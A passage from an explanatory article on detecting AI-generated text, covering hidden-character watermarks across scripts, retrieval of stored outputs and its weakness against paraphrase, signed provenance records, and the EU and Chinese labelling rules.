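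The Chinese version of that sentence has no spaces. For Chinese and Japanese, Sato and colleagues add an invisible variation selector, a code that picks one of several ways to draw a character, after every second Chinese character. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) describes another method, which works between any two letters and uses one zero-width character for 0 and another for 1.

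*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information such characters can hold in 40 language varieties and 24 scripts. If a character has *k* interchangeable forms, the choice among them stores log₂ *k* bits, so eight forms store three bits. Counting both look-alikes and invisible characters, ordinary English text can hold 7.09 bits per character and Khmer 2.14. Script accounts for 96% of the variation between languages. Unicode has many mathematical and full-width versions of Latin letters, but almost none of letters in South Asian scripts. Some invisible characters also change how letters join in Arabic and many South Asian scripts, so the software can't use them there.

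With this much capacity, a detector needs very little text. To catch 95% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, it needed about two characters of Persian or five of Khmer. After a simulated copy and paste that removed zero-width characters, it needed about two characters of English and 93 characters of Lao, which is only a sentence or two.

A bigger limitation is that this detector needs the original, unmarked text to work out which substitutes were available at each position. A provider that still has the original could compare the two texts instead.

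Sato and colleagues' detector doesn't need the original text or a key, so anyone could add its watermark to text a person wrote. Unusual characters also appear in text without a watermark. In April 2025, the education company Rumi reported that two OpenAI models were putting narrow no-break spaces in long answers, which looked like a hidden watermark. OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. French typesetters use the same character before some punctuation marks, and Khmer writers often separate words with zero-width spaces. A detector therefore has to account for which characters are normal in each language.

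### What removes hidden characters

Someone who retypes a text enters ordinary characters, and a translator writes a new text, so neither normally reproduces the mark. Software can also remove it by accident, because many programs normalise text by replacing variant characters with standard ones. NFKC, a common form of this, turns U+2004 back into an ordinary space but leaves the Cyrillic *а* alone, because that is a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. In Nemecek and colleagues' tests, NFKC left 93% of look-alike pairs from different scripts intact. When they combined it with Unicode's defences against look-alikes, detection fell to about chance in all 40 languages.

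Hidden characters can also break source code, because a compiler reads the stored characters, not their appearance. Nemecek and colleagues didn't test whether marked programs compile, but in many cases the programming language's rules determine the result. Python reports a syntax error if U+2004 appears outside a comment or quoted text, so Sato and colleagues' method would break the first line of the price function, `def total(prices):`. The JavaScript version would still run, because JavaScript treats U+2004 as a space.

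Both languages allow Cyrillic letters in variable names, but `result` with a Cyrillic *е* is a different name from `result` with a Latin *e*. If the software changed only the last occurrence, the function would try to return a variable that doesn't exist. Comments are safer, although a security tool might flag the characters there too, since attackers have used the same kinds of character to hide logic in source code.

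### Searching a store of past outputs

A provider can also keep every answer its model writes and search them for a match. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested this as follows:

1. The provider stores each output in a form that software can search.
2. The detector compares a suspect text with every stored output and finds the closest one.
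3. If the similarity is above a threshold, the detector reports a match.

They tested two measures of similarity. One compares embeddings. The other finds the best match with BM25, a standard search method that looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, and then measures how many words the suspect text shares with that match.

An unedited output always matches its stored copy. To test edited ones, the team built a paraphrasing model, DIPPER, and had it reword and reorder answers from GPT2-XL. At a 1% false positive rate, KGW's detector caught 55.8% of the most heavily rewritten answers. Searching 9,000 stored outputs caught 95.2% with BM25 and 75.4% with embeddings. The search works less well on short text. In a separate test with 2 million stored outputs, BM25 caught fewer than 25% of paraphrases cut to 20 tokens, and its detection rate levelled off at about 50 tokens.

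Repeated paraphrasing reduces detection further. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a 75% drop in detection after five rounds, although it's unclear how much of the original meaning was left.

### Could the search match a translation?

Krishna and colleagues ran these tests on English text, so their figures don't show how well a search would match a translation. An English answer and its French translation would share little that BM25 could match except names and numbers. Multilingual embeddings could match the two by meaning, but embeddings were the weaker method in English. The catch rate for embeddings fell from 87.7% to 75.4% when the store grew from one model's answers to three models' answers to the same questions. An embedding may show that two texts answer the same question without showing that one is a version of the other.

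Translating the suspect text back into English before searching seems more promising. STEAM does this for watermarks, but it needs the original tokens to return next to the same neighbours, while BM25 needs only enough of the same words, in any order. DIPPER also gives some reason for optimism. It learned to paraphrase from pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels, so its rewrites may differ from the original in some of the ways a translated text would. The approach still needs a test on real translations that measures both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

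### More stored texts, more false matches

As with STEAM's 20 translations, every extra comparison is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts when the store holds 15 million outputs. If every output adds the same independent chance of a false match, the rate for a store of N outputs is

1 − 0.99^(N / 15 million)

Krishna and colleagues assume 5 million queries a day for a popular chatbot, or about 1.8 billion a year. With that many outputs stored, the same threshold would flag about 70% of human-written texts. The false-positive rate would probably rise more slowly than this, because many stored answers are near-copies of one another, but the provider would still have to raise the threshold. If a teacher could limit the search to the two weeks in which students wrote an essay, it would cover about 70 million outputs, and the false-positive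 rate would be about 5%.

A higher threshold catches fewer paraphrases. When the team increased the store from 1 million to 15 million outputs and kept false positives at 1%, the share caught fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text based on books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text based on Wikipedia. They had no larger collection to test.

Short programs would be especially prone to false matches. Thousands of users may ask for a function that adds up a list, and a student who writes one unaided may produce the same code as a stored answer. Renaming the variables would also hide many true matches from a search that compares words. Comparing what the programs do wouldn't help, because every correct solution would match. Krishna and colleagues warn that detection may be impossible for any task with few possible answers, such as translating a single sentence.

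Memorised text causes false alarms too. If a model recites the Gettysburg Address, the store will contain a speech that Abraham Lincoln wrote, and the detector may attribute it to the model. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the model's training data to recognise such cases.

### The privacy cost

Storage is cheap. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's outputs would take up about 5 terabytes a month, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk. But those outputs can repeat private details from users' prompts, and someone could submit guesses to the detector to learn whether a particular text is stored. Krishna and colleagues propose giving access only to trusted users such as teachers, limiting the number of searches, and returning only a yes or no. These measures limit what outsiders can learn, but the provider would still hold the private details.

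Each provider can search only its own outputs. A model that people run on their own computers leaves no central record at all.

### Signed records

A digital signature can link a file to whoever issued it. The provider's software calculates a hash of the content, which changes if even one character changes. It then uses a private key to sign the hash together with the time and a statement such as "AI-generated". Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

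A valid signature proves that the key holder made that statement about exactly that content, but not that the statement is true. A student could paste a chatbot's answer into a document and sign it as their own work. A missing signature proves nothing, because most human-written files don't have one.

The record is also easy to lose. If it is stored in a Word file's metadata, for example, copying a paragraph into an email leaves it behind. IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), from a standards body for the news industry, notes that images can lose their metadata in the same way, including records that follow C2PA, a widely used standard for signed metadata. A translation is new content, so the old signature doesn't cover it. The translation software would have to issue a new record that refers to the original.

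Programmers can sign their work in Git, a system that records each set of changes to a project as a commit. The signature covers the author's name, the message, the previous commit and a hash that depends on every file in the project. It works the same way for Python, Haskell or Tamil prose. Later edits don't invalidate it, because the signed version stays in the project's history. But it usually shows who submitted the code, not whether a person or a model wrote it, unless the AI tool signs with its own key. The signature also doesn't carry over when someone copies a function into another project or merges several commits into a new one.

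### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make them detectable as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this duty.

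The guidelines exclude source code, database queries and configuration files. They say source code may include comments that form an integral part of it. On the European Commission's current reading, providers therefore don't have to use any of the code watermarks researchers have developed. In December 2025, the Commission's first draft of a code of practice for AI providers still treated the marking of software code as an open question (*Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza*, 2025). A separate explanation or manual that a coding tool writes probably still counts as text, according to the law firm William Fry's commentary, *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*. In the Code Acrostic tests, such explanations carried most of the detectable signal.

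Signatories to the European Commission's final, voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) must put an imperceptible watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens. They don't have to add metadata to plain text, which can't carry it, but Word files, PDFs and web pages need both a watermark and signed metadata. Because watermarks in plain text are less reliable, a provider may restrict the detector to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers.

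A store of past outputs is optional and isn't enough on its own. If a provider keeps one, it must limit how long it holds the outputs and let users control what it stores, so a search could miss older texts. A provider using hidden characters would probably find it hard to meet the code's robustness requirement, which says a marking system should withstand changes such as look-alike substitutions, inserted and deleted characters, and printing and scanning.

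The 200-token limit corresponds to different amounts of text in different languages. With a tokenizer that uses two tokens per Tamil letter, the duty would begin at about 100 letters. Under the code, signatories must test their detectors on content of varied length, size, diversity and meaning, but the reliability and robustness measures don't mention any language or include a requirement for separate results by language.

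The robustness list includes "translation cycles", which presumably means translating a text into another language and back, but it doesn't mention text that stays in the second language. The guidelines treat AI translations as minor alterations that need no mark, whereas AI summaries do need one. If a chatbot writes a marked English article and a separate program translates it into German, the translation will probably destroy the watermark, and on this reading the translation program doesn't have to add another. Signatories must try to preserve metadata on files that their systems transform, which could keep the label on a translated Word document but wouldn't help with pasted text.

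### What China's rules require

China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, rely more on visible labels. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* explains that providers must clearly label generated text as well as other media. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the format. For example, the label can include "AI" as ordinary text or a superscript, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*.

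Article 5 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also requires a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. The rules encourage but don't require watermarks in the content itself, according to Asia Growth Partners' *AI Generated Content Labeling Measures*. Text pasted from a chatbot may therefore have no hidden mark.

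Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* gives the standard's definition of generated content in English. The definition lists text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes as examples but doesn't mention source code or translation. A visible label could survive translation better than a watermark, because a translator would normally translate the label with the rest of the text, but anyone who edits the text can delete it.
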